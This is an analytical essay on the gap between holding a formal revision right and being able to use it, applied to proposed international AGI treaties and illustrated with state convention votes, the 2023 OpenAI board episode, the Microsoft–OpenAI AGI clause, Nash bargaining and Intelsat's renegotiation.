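# Formal revision rights and the practical capacity to use them

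## What a revision right is and why AI agreements are given one

A revision right is a legal power to change, reopen or end an agreement, or to force talks about it. Treaties, trade pacts and commercial contracts commonly contain one because people who sign agreements meant to last decades expect to get some things wrong. The right's beneficiaries are the people or states it exists to protect, usually the weaker side. The stronger party is the side that controls the asset or technology the agreement is about.

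Several recent proposals for governing advanced AI rely on revision rights. One is a plain-English treaty for an AI project that several governments would run together, drafted by the philosopher William MacAskill. It was published in January 2026 as an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. The treaty would be an interim agreement, to be replaced later by a definitive one. Members would have to make the definitive arrangements within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2043, for example, they would have two years. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15%, which raises the question of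 what those eight could obtain when the deadline came.

### Why the terms would be provisional

MacAskill uses "AGI" to mean an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Some writers use a much less demanding definition. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. MacAskill's examples are a 100,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms within a year, and an economy that doubles every year. At that growth rate, output would be 32 times as large by the end of the five-year window.

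A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), connects this to treaty drafting. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what the system will obey, and the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board will soon control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other actors. In that case, the voting rules that negotiators wrote for a research consortium would have become the constitution of something close to a world government.

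Forethought treats this as one of several possibilities. AI progress could hit bottlenecks, competitors could catch up, and nobody yet knows how fast or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. But a founder who takes the possibility seriously is, in part, drafting a government for the world after AGI. Forethought thinks this is very hard and expects people to do it much better after more thought and with help from AGI and superintelligence. It therefore advises putting a time limit on the first arrangement and requiring the members to renegotiate.

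Revision rights reflect a fear of getting stuck with a bad settlement as well as a hope of better judgement. MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but this is the last of his five goals, which he lists in rough order of importance, starting with political feasibility. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until they know much more about the world after an intelligence explosion and have reflected at length on their values. It defends some exceptions, because certain bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

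Governments have a simpler motive, which predates AI. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares clauses that let a state revise or leave a treaty to insurance policies. A state is more willing to join, and to accept demanding commitments, if it can get out when the agreement disappoints. But a party may also use the clause to avoid its duties when they become inconvenient, and the others, expecting this, put less effort into making the agreement work.

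In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) applies similar reasoning to a treaty that would cap the computing power developers may use to train an AI system. Governments will probably change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out, and they are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

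Not all advocates of AI treaties want provisional terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of unlimited duration. Members could leave on 12 months' notice, subject to conditions, but the treaty would have no renewal date. Finke acknowledges that when a treaty restricting a technology has an end date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing to speed up.

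### The right as a legal power

In legal theory, the formal side of a revision right is a "legal power", the term the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld used in 1913 for a person's ability to change a legal relation by a voluntary act. In one of his examples, a landowner writes to someone offering to sell a plot for $10,000. Once the letter arrives, and until the owner withdraws the offer, the recipient can bind both of them to a sale by posting an acceptance. The owner is under a "liability", Hohfeld's term for being exposed to another person's power to change one's legal position. If the plot is worth $15,000, he estimated, the power is worth about $5,000 to the recipient.

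Hohfeld distinguished this legal power from the physical power needed to exercise it. Someone who has received an offer but is too snowed in to reach a postbox still has the legal power to accept it.

Revision rights are legal powers in this sense, though most give their holder less power than the land buyer has. The buyer can bring about the sale alone, while a state that invokes a typical review clause can only oblige the other parties to meet and talk. Anything further requires their consent.

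### Six kinds of revision right

Helfer classifies the mechanisms that make treaties flexible by whether a state can use them alone or needs the other parties. Revision rights vary in this respect and in their fallback rule, which sets the terms that apply if the parties reach no new agreement. Escape clauses are not revision rights, because they let a party temporarily suspend its duties in an emergency without changing the terms.

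| Revision right | Who may start it | Whose consent it needs | If the parties agree nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Any party, by proposing one | All parties, or whatever majority the text requires | Old terms continue |
| Review clause | A date in the text, or a party's request | As for an amendment | Old terms continue |
| Renegotiation clause | A date or event in the text | The parties to the new agreement | Whatever fallback rule the text contains, if any |
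| Fixed term | The calendar | All parties, for a renewal | The agreement lapses |
| Exit | Any party, by giving notice | Nobody else's | The leaver is free; in a treaty among many states the rest stay bound |
| Trigger | Whoever may declare or certify the event | Depends on the right that the event opens | Depends on the right that the event opens |

Parties ordinarily change an agreement by amending it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, amended their partnership agreement in April 2026, which required both companies' consent. For states, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that supplies default rules for other treaties, allows amendment by agreement. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a member that declines to join it. MacAskill's draft provides otherwise. An amendment would need two-thirds of the votes, so none could pass without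 the United States.

A review clause adds a duty to meet and reconsider the agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly, according to Forethought, because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible. A review clause does not oblige anyone to accept a change, and if the parties disagree, the existing terms stay the same.

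Under a renegotiation clause, the parties must try to agree on new terms, and the existing terms are openly temporary. MacAskill modelled his renegotiation clause on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, whose members replaced their interim agreement with the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*. His clause has a deadline but no fallback rule, so it is unclear whether the interim terms would continue or lapse if the members reached the deadline without a deal.

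A fixed-term agreement ends unless its parties renew it, and any party can block renewal by withholding its consent, without needing a reason. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and could be extended by no more than five years. Finke records that the two governments extended it a month before it was due to end, and that it has now expired.

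Drafters can also combine a review clause with a fixed term, as in the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The three governments held their first joint review on 1 July 2026. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* reports that Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the agreement for another 16 years and the United States declined. The existing terms stay in force for now. The law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that reviews will take place every year until either the three heads of government confirm an extension in writing or the agreement expires on 1 July 2036.

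Exit is the revision right closest to the land buyer's power, because a state can use it alone, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In a random sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60% had an exit clause, most often with six or twelve months' notice. Most exit clauses let a state leave without giving a reason. Arms-control treaties do require reasons, but they generally let the departing state judge whether those reasons suffice. Helfer also counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties registered with the United Nations.

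Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The length of notice matters more when a treaty covers something that changes quickly. Finke recommends four months for his AI treaty because a rival outside it might be able to build a data centre that could match the leading signatories in that time. Whatever the notice period, withdrawal releases a party from the old terms but gives it no power to write new ones.

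A trigger opens a revision right on an event instead of a date, so it matters who may declare that the event has happened. The best-known case in AI is Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, the original investment deal let OpenAI alone claim to have reached AGI, and Microsoft could then lose access to future models. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. The companies left the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it unchanged in a joint statement of February 2026, which programmer Simon Willison quotes in his dated history of the clause.

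Two months later, the companies replaced the trigger, which somebody would have had to certify, with fixed dates, which are harder to dispute. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) published in April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives a reason why AGI is an awkward trigger. Nobody can settle whether a system counts as AGI until someone has fixed a working definition and a certification procedure, and fixing those is itself an exercise of authority. In Hohfeld's terms, the certifier holds a legal power over everyone whose rights depend on the answer. MacAskill's draft defines AGI and leaves the date of AGI to an expert committee "if necessary". Choosing that committee is not on his list of major decisions, which need a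 two-thirds vote, so on a plain reading a simple majority could choose it. The United States would have that majority by itself.

General treaty law has a trigger of its own, but it is of little use here. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to end or leave a treaty, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed, and the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks the rule might apply if a state outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. For the arrival of AGI, the last condition is the obstacle, because a government that signed a treaty with AGI in its title could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. Drafters who want AGI's arrival to reopen the terms therefore have to write that right into the text.

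The eight smaller founders in MacAskill's project would have a written right to reopen the terms. He would also give them physical safeguards such as access to kill switches for the data centres and a share of the encrypted files that make up the AI model. Yet the event that starts their five-year wait could also start the intelligence explosion. That explosion is his reason for waiting, but it is also the most likely way for whoever controls the project to stop needing the founders' agreement. Once the balance between the parties has shifted that far, can the founders still gain anything by using their right, and can drafters do anything in advance to ensure that they can?

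## The difference between holding the right and being able to use it

The eight smaller founders would still hold their right to new talks however far the balance between the parties shifted. Their gains from those talks would depend on their practical capacity, meaning the bargaining power, information and coordination that let beneficiaries get a result from a revision right when they need it. A right that is still valid in law but whose holders lack practical capacity is a nominal right.

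### Four conditions

Beneficiaries have practical capacity when they meet four conditions:

- Information: they can find out that a change is warranted.
- Coordination: they can agree on a demand and present it.
- Bargaining power: they can impose the change themselves, or make refusal costly for the stronger party.
- Timing: they can do all of this on the date that matters.

The right is nominal if any of these is missing, because strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. A government may know exactly which term is unfair and have a dozen allies who agree, and still get nothing from a stronger party that can refuse without consequences.

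A state needs information, coordination and bargaining power together to use a revision right, so its practical capacity is more fragile than any one condition suggests. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being in place on the date that matters. If those chances are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. In practice they are probably linked, since a rich state can buy good analysts as well as leverage, and the true figure would then be between 51% and 80%.

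Bargaining power can take two forms because some revision rights need another party's consent and others don't. Holders who can use the right alone, like Hohfeld's land buyer, can impose the change. Holders who need consent have to make refusing worse for the other party than conceding.

A revision right is useful only while using it could still change the outcome, and the review date in the text may fall outside that period. The review may come too early, before anyone knows what to ask for, or too late, when a stronger party no longer needs anyone's signature.

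Practical capacity also depends on what a state demands. A small state might be able to use its revision right to win a seat on a technical committee but have no chance of using it to win a larger share of the votes.

### Neighbouring ideas

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls drew a similar distinction between liberty and the worth of liberty. On his account, a poor citizen and a rich one have the same freedom to stand for office, but it is worth more to the rich citizen, who can afford to use it. Rawls accepted unequal worth for most liberties, but he wanted institutions to keep the worth of political liberties roughly equal regardless of wealth. Revision rights resemble political liberties because they exist to give the weaker side some influence over the rules.

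Rawls tied the worth of a liberty to a person's own means, but beneficiaries can keep all their means and still lose practical capacity because the other side has grown more powerful. If AGI made Germany twice as rich and the United States a hundred times as rich, Germany would have more resources than before but probably less influence over the treaty.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring people's freedom by their means, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A bicycle is little use to someone who cannot ride. Sen's alternative measure, capability, is the range of things an individual can actually do or be. But a revision right often belongs to a group, whose members must agree before they can use it against a counterpart who may resist.

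Peter Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), comes nearest to the timing condition. Ability is what someone could do in suitable circumstances, and ableness is what they can do in their actual circumstances. In Morriss's example, poor people have the ability to eat caviar, since they are physically capable of it, but lack the ableness because they cannot pay for it. A delegation with good lawyers and loyal allies may likewise have the ability to renegotiate but lack the ableness this year. Practical capacity requires more than ableness to perform the act, however. A state at a review conference is able to submit its proposal, but the proposal may make no progress.

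The closest counterpart in political economy is the difference between de jure power, which political institutions allocate, and de facto power, which comes from money, force or organisation. In the model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), a reform that gives citizens more de jure power also gives the elite a reason to invest more in de facto power. This investment can offset the reform partly or completely. Democracy may survive and still produce economic institutions that favour the elite.

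Louisiana is an extreme example. From 1870 the US Constitution barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. That federal right did not change between 1896 and 1904, but the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 to about 1,300 after a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests.

De facto power is a broader idea than practical capacity because it includes power that doesn't depend on a formal right, such as a general's control of tanks. But the model is still relevant to anyone drafting a revision right. Granting the right may prompt the stronger party to start working against it, so the holders' capacity on the day of signing is a poor guide to their capacity later.

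Two recent works on AI apply similar ideas to whole societies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe people handing one decision after another to automated systems, each time for good reasons, until they keep their formal authority but have no effective influence. They define meaningful agency as a practical ability to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They also distinguish having little influence now from having lost it permanently, which would mean that no realistic way to restore it remained. Similarly, a right that exists only in name can become usable again if its holders regain the condition they lacked.

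*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of their subgroups must also be compatible. These requirements roughly cover the four conditions, and the paper counts acting at the wrong time as one way of losing control. Its definition is wider because it applies to any goal, with or without an opponent or a legal right.

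They also exclude goals that would come about without any action, such as the sun rising. A definition of practical capacity needs the same exclusion. If the stronger party would have offered the concession anyway, the beneficiaries were lucky, and having the right made no difference.

### What an unused right can mean

Many revision rights go unused for decades. The general review conference that Article 109 of the UN Charter provides for has never met, and states have withdrawn from only a small fraction of the treaties in Helfer's count. Disuse alone does not show that such rights are nominal. Morriss uses the term "exercise fallacy" for confusing having a power with exercising it. Sen makes a similar point with two hungry people, one who is fasting and could eat, and one who has no food.

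A revision right may go unused for at least three reasons. Its holders may be content with the agreement, or they may want a change but lack the capacity to get it. The right may also work as a threat, with the stronger party making concessions to keep the holders from using it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this effect the rule of anticipated reactions. The right is nominal, as defined above, only in the second case.

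The possible explanations for an unused right leave different evidence. If the threat of using it works, concessions should come shortly before the holders can act. If the holders are unable to use it, that should show when they try and fail. Contentment is harder to detect, because people who have given up can look just like people who are satisfied. Cases in which somebody regularly asks the holders what they want help distinguish the two.

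### Votes on calling a state convention

The constitutions of fourteen American states require a vote every ten to twenty years, depending on the state, on whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding* (2025) explains that this arrangement gives the people three votes: one on whether to hold a convention, one to elect its delegates and one on whether to approve what the delegates propose. Its purpose is to let voters bypass a legislature that would not reform itself. But the legislature has more power than the voters here, because it controls much of the process for holding the vote and convening the delegates.

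No vote held under this right has led to a convention in four decades. The last successful call was in Rhode Island in 1984, according to concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*. Seven of the 19 votes that the site lists from 1965 to 1984 led to a convention, but none of the 36 from 1986 to 2022 did. Calls in Rhode Island in 2024 and Michigan in 2026 also failed, bringing the run of failures to 38. The results below include the three cases since 1970 in which a majority voted yes and no convention followed.

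| State and year | Voting yes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1970 | 50.3% | A lawsuit over how the state ran the vote, then a "no" in 1972 |
| Rhode Island, 1984 | 53.8% | A convention |
| Oklahoma, 1990 | No vote | The legislature refused to hold one |
| Hawaii, 1996 | 50.6% | No convention, then a "no" in 1998 |
| Maryland, 2010 | 54.4% | No convention |
| New York, 2017 | 17.0% | No convention |
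| Alaska, 2022 | 29.6% | No convention |
| Michigan, 2026 | 24.5%, with 15% of votes counted | No convention |

Michigan asks its voters every 16 years whether to call a constitutional convention. They last said yes in 1961 and refused in 1978, 1994, 2010 and on 3 November 2026. Opponents in 2026 ranged from Planned Parenthood of Michigan to Right to Life of Michigan (Dailey, 2026, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*). Labour, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million against the proposal (House, 2026, *Michigan elections*). They argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps removing provisions that voters had approved, such as the 2022 amendment protecting access to abortion.

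Michigan's three-to-one vote against a convention appears to reflect contentment. It is hard to explain by poor organisation, especially as voters passed a citizens' initiative the same day banning campaign spending by regulated utilities and large state contractors. Results across the states only weakly support the idea that voters refuse conventions because they have an easier way to get what they want. Citizens can propose constitutional amendments by petition in six of the 14 states, including Michigan, though only within narrow limits in Illinois. In the most recent votes with available figures, the yes share averaged about a third both in those six states and in the eight where citizens cannot propose amendments. The comparison is crude, since it covers few states and some of the votes are decades old, but a strong effect should be visible in it.

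A better explanation is that in all 14 states, the ballot question is about a convention with an open agenda. A voter who wants one particular change has to put the whole constitution at risk to get it, and cannot know who the delegates will be. Of the four conditions, the weak one is coordination, because the procedure gives voters no way to agree on a demand before they use the right. Opponents use this weakness when they warn people who may well want reform that special interests would control the convention.

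Supporters of conventions reply, with good reason, that nothing the delegates write takes effect until voters approve it. The opponents' remaining argument is about cost and delay. An official of the Michigan Chamber of Commerce predicted "years of uncertainty and gridlock". Cost and delay are reason enough to vote no for a voter who thinks a convention would probably end in a second refusal.

There is little sign that the possibility of a convention put pressure on legislators. The citizens' initiative did, as Republican leaders in the state House tried to keep the measure off the ballot by passing a version of it as an ordinary law, which Democrats said could be easier to amend or overturn later. Dailey reports no similar offer to head off a convention, and legislators had little to fear from one because voters had refused by wide margins since 1978.

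The cases in which voters wanted a convention are more troubling. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted yes than no, but neither state held a convention. According to concon.info, the legislatures exploited vague wording to argue that the call needed a majority of everyone who voted on anything in that election, so that leaving the question blank had the same effect as voting no. The site belongs to J.H. Snider, who campaigns for conventions, and "exploited" is his judgement, but the vote counts are not in dispute. Two cases are few, and Hawaii's majority was very thin, but no other call since 1984 has received more yes votes than no votes.

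Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every 20 years on whether to call a constitutional convention, but the last one took place in 1970. The legislature refused to hold the 1990 vote. In 1994 it asked voters to abolish the requirement, and when they declined, it still did not hold the vote. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Oklahoma’s Mandatory Constitutional Convention Referendum* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Michael L. Smith, who finds the mandate abstract and short on detail. Most of the 13 other states with such a requirement specify who must call the vote and what the question must look like.

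In 2026 Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, himself ordered a vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention. The vote is set for 6 April 2027, according to concon.info. The state's current attorney general and a former one say he had no authority to order it (Hoberock 2026, *Current, former attorneys general say Stitt constitutional convention measure is illegal*). A former legislator has sued to challenge the order (Ramos 2026, *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention*).

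Michigan and Oklahoma had much the same right. Its first step worked in Michigan, where the vote took place on schedule and people used it to refuse, but in Oklahoma the right existed only on paper for more than 35 years. A reader in 1970 would have found little warning of this in Oklahoma's clause, except that it did not say who had to act.

### A right that was used and still failed

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Four of the six directors backed the decision. The power to dismiss a chief executive is a right to end an agreement, and the board could use it without the consent of investors or anyone else outside the board. The directors held this right on behalf of humanity, the non-profit's stated beneficiary.

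Microsoft had put a reported $13 billion into OpenAI and supplied its computing power. By Monday it had offered Altman a job running a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board brought him back and resigned. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

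Nobody showed that the directors had exceeded their powers. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode, and OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the firm had found the dismissal to be within the board's discretion, although Altman's conduct had not made it necessary. The directors could lawfully have kept Altman out and let most of the staff leave, but they could not accept that outcome. The bargaining power condition therefore needs a stricter reading. Beneficiaries have imposed a change only if it lasts, which excludes a change that others can force them to reverse within five days.

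The board may simply have handled things badly. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they told the staff very little. They might have prevailed if they had laid out their evidence and won over Microsoft and the senior managers beforehand. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said they did not try because they believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. If they were right, the time and openness needed to build support would have deprived them of the chance to act.

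The episode does not show which account is correct, but under both, the board's right existed only on paper for the demand it actually made. The right was of some use for smaller demands, since Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained only in March 2024, and the departing directors got their outside review.

### A test for any clause

The conditions can be turned into five questions about any revision right. An answer should name something specific, such as a person, a body, a date or a cost, so "the parties will consult" is too vague.

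1. Which change are the beneficiaries most likely to need, and who would have to use the right to get it?
2. How will those people learn that the change is warranted, and can the stronger party keep the information from them?
3. Whose agreement do they need before they can make one demand, and how long will it take to get?
4. If the stronger party refuses the change, or later sets out to reverse it, what does it lose, and what do the beneficiaries lose by insisting?
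5. Will the answers to questions 2 to 4 still hold on the date when the beneficiaries need the change?

If the right has existed for some time without producing a change, it helps to look for times when the holders tried to use it, and for concessions the other side made just before they could.

OpenAI's original right to declare AGI is a good test case because it was so strong on paper. Declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to later models. OpenAI's own laboratory would have produced the evidence, and a single board could have made the declaration, so questions 2 and 3 have good answers.

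OpenAI relied for years on Microsoft's money and data centres. Microsoft could have disputed in court whether a system met the contract's definition of AGI, and the two companies would have had to either keep working together or stop while the case ran. Much would have depended on how far OpenAI had found other suppliers by then.

OpenAI never made the declaration, and it later accepted the expert panel. It may have had too much to lose by using the right, or it may have benefited from the right by trading it away. Telling which would require knowing what Microsoft gave up in return for the panel, and that is hard to isolate because the companies changed many other terms in the same deal.

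## Bargaining power and the cost of refusing

How much the stronger party loses by refusing a change depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, which economists call the disagreement point.

### How walk-away payoffs set the terms

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable bargain between two people should satisfy, such as leaving no gains unclaimed and treating the parties alike if their positions are alike. He proved that only one division meets all his conditions. When the parties are dividing something like money and have equal bargaining weights, each side gets its walk-away payoff plus half the surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting both walk-away payoffs.

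Suppose a beneficiary and a stronger party are renegotiating how to divide 100. If the talks fail, the beneficiary gets 30 and the stronger party gets 40. Agreement therefore creates a surplus of 30, which they split equally, so the beneficiary ends up with 45. Some years later they renegotiate under the same clause, but without a deal the beneficiary would now get 5 and the stronger party 85. The surplus is now 10, so the beneficiary ends up with only 10, even though its right to renegotiate has not changed.

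If *b* is the beneficiary's walk-away payoff and *s* is the stronger party's, the beneficiary's share simplifies to (100 + *b* − *s*) / 2. The share falls by half a point for every point that *b* falls or *s* rises. In the example it fell by 35 points, mostly because the stronger party's alternative improved. That improvement accounts for 22.5 points, and the decline in the beneficiary's own alternative accounts for the other 12.5.

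Bargaining weights reflect that one side may be the better negotiator. Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, suggest reading a party's weight as its chance of being the one who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A beneficiary with a weight of 0.7 would take 70% of the surplus. Negotiating skill is worth less as the surplus shrinks. If the beneficiary's walk-away payoff is 5 and the other party's is 85, a beneficiary that captured the entire surplus of 10 would get 15, half of the 30 it could once have had by walking out.

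Some economists think Nash's rule gives alternatives too much influence. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued that someone who already expects 50 from a deal can't credibly threaten to leave for 30. On their view, the parties split the total equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, and that party then gets just enough to stay. The results of their 1989 laboratory experiment fitted this rule better than Nash's. In the example, their rule gives the beneficiary 50 in the first talks and 15 in the second. Nash's rule gives different amounts, but the beneficiary's share falls sharply under both.

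Watson and colleagues point out that when two parties renegotiate a contract, the contract already in force determines what each gets if they fail to agree. Walk-away payoffs therefore depend partly on how that contract was drafted. In their main example, a manager and a worker write a contract with light monitoring now and heavy monitoring later, and each time the heavy monitoring is about to begin, they renegotiate to avoid it. The heavy monitoring never happens, but it affects every deal they make because it would begin if they failed to agree.

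### When one side will probably win everything

Forethought gives a starker example, in which the United States and China are each trying to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without a deal, one of them wins and gets 10,000 units of resources, and the other gets 1. The example assumes that both have logarithmic utility, meaning that they value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

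At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore accept any split that gave them more than 100, which leaves a great deal to bargain over. Forethought calculates this range of acceptable splits, and Nash's rule picks one point within it. Halving the surplus in units would be wrong here, because a unit is worth much more to a side that has few. The general form of the rule chooses the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. If *x* is the weaker side's share and *q* is its chance of winning, that means maximising

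(log₁₀ *x* − 4*q*) × (log₁₀(10,000 − *x*) − 4(1 − *q*)).

At even odds, each side gets 5,000. If one side's chance of winning rises to 95%, the weaker side's share falls to about 620.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Guaranteed amount the weaker side values as much as the gamble | Weaker side's share under Nash bargaining | Most the stronger side would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
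| 80% | 6.3 | 2,150 | 8,415 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1,150 | 6,019 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 620 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 150 | 880 |

The weaker side gets a little more than its chance of winning times the whole pie, so it can roughly predict its share from the odds. The choice of utility function makes little difference. If both sides valued every unit equally, the weaker side's share at 95% would be about 500 instead of 620. Halving the surplus in units, the method rejected above, would give it about 1,850, still well under half of what it could get at even odds.

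The result depends mainly on the assumption that no earlier deal is still enforceable. If the two powers had agreed on 5,000 each when the odds were even, and someone could still hold them to it, the weaker side would get 5,000 by refusing a new deal and could turn down anything less. The collapse happens only if the earlier deal has expired or the stronger side can break it. The calculation also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, that one side or the other is certain to win without a deal, and that the winner will honour whatever split they reach. The last assumption raises a commitment problem of its own, which gets worse as power shifts.

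The example also leaves out any damage that the weaker side could do by refusing. Forethought mentions a proposal by Hendrycks and others under which each power would keep the ability to disable the other's AI systems. Suppose a failed negotiation led to a contest so destructive that the winner was left with 1,000 units instead of 10,000. With the odds still at 95%, the weaker side's share under Nash bargaining would be about 2,400, nearly four times as much. Its own payoff from walking away would be slightly worse, but it would gain because the stronger side would lose much more if the negotiation failed.

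### Intelsat's interim terms

Leverage can also shift towards the beneficiaries. In Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill modelled his renegotiation clause, weaker members used a revision right and got much of what they wanted.

In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to build a global communications satellite system with other countries. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and because it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to launch a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated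 as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

Those terms left the United States in control. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, as printed in the UK Treaty Series (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes, western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5% between them. Countries that joined later could receive no more than 17% in total, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. (Forethought gives 60.1% and 50.5%, but a 17% cut from 60.1% would have left the United States just short of a majority.) COMSAT also managed the system.

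The other members had some bargaining power. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For several of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for good.

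The United States conceded the renegotiation clause in return for these terms. Its negotiators expected to trade promises about the later agreement for early control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The clause was unusually specific. It required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the report had to reflect "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The permanent arrangements had to protect members' investments, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give all parties a chance to help determine general policy.

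The fallback rule, however, favoured the Americans, because the interim terms stayed in force until definitive ones replaced them. The agreement did not specify when they would count as replaced, as COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969) pointed out when the conference opened. Any dissatisfied government could leave on three months' notice, but it would have had to pay its share of existing commitments and would still have had no satellites. Under the treaty text alone, the United States could have attended the conference, agreed to nothing and kept its majority.

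### What the other members won

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Leonard Marks, chairman of the American delegation, thought one meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the delegation for most of the last year and a half, described them in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Intelsat had 69 members at the time of the talks, and most of them wanted an international organisation in place of what Washburn called "very much a creature of the United States".

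The Americans at first defended most of what they had. A briefing paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, records their proposal to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present" and to add a weak annual assembly of members. They also opposed any satellite system outside Intelsat. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and after another year of drafting the conference agreed a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, once two-thirds of the members had signed.

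| Issue | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | At most 40%, however much the country used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own executive, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| Regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed, after consulting Intelsat |
| Governing bodies | One committee, with votes by quota | A board with weighted votes, a meeting of the telecommunications operators, and an assembly with one vote per country |

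COMSAT went on running the satellites under contract for six years. After that, Intelsat was to contract out the work "to the maximum extent practicable", which kept the company involved for longer. Even so, the concessions were evidently real, since Washburn recalled that COMSAT's chairman took the outcome almost as a personal defeat.

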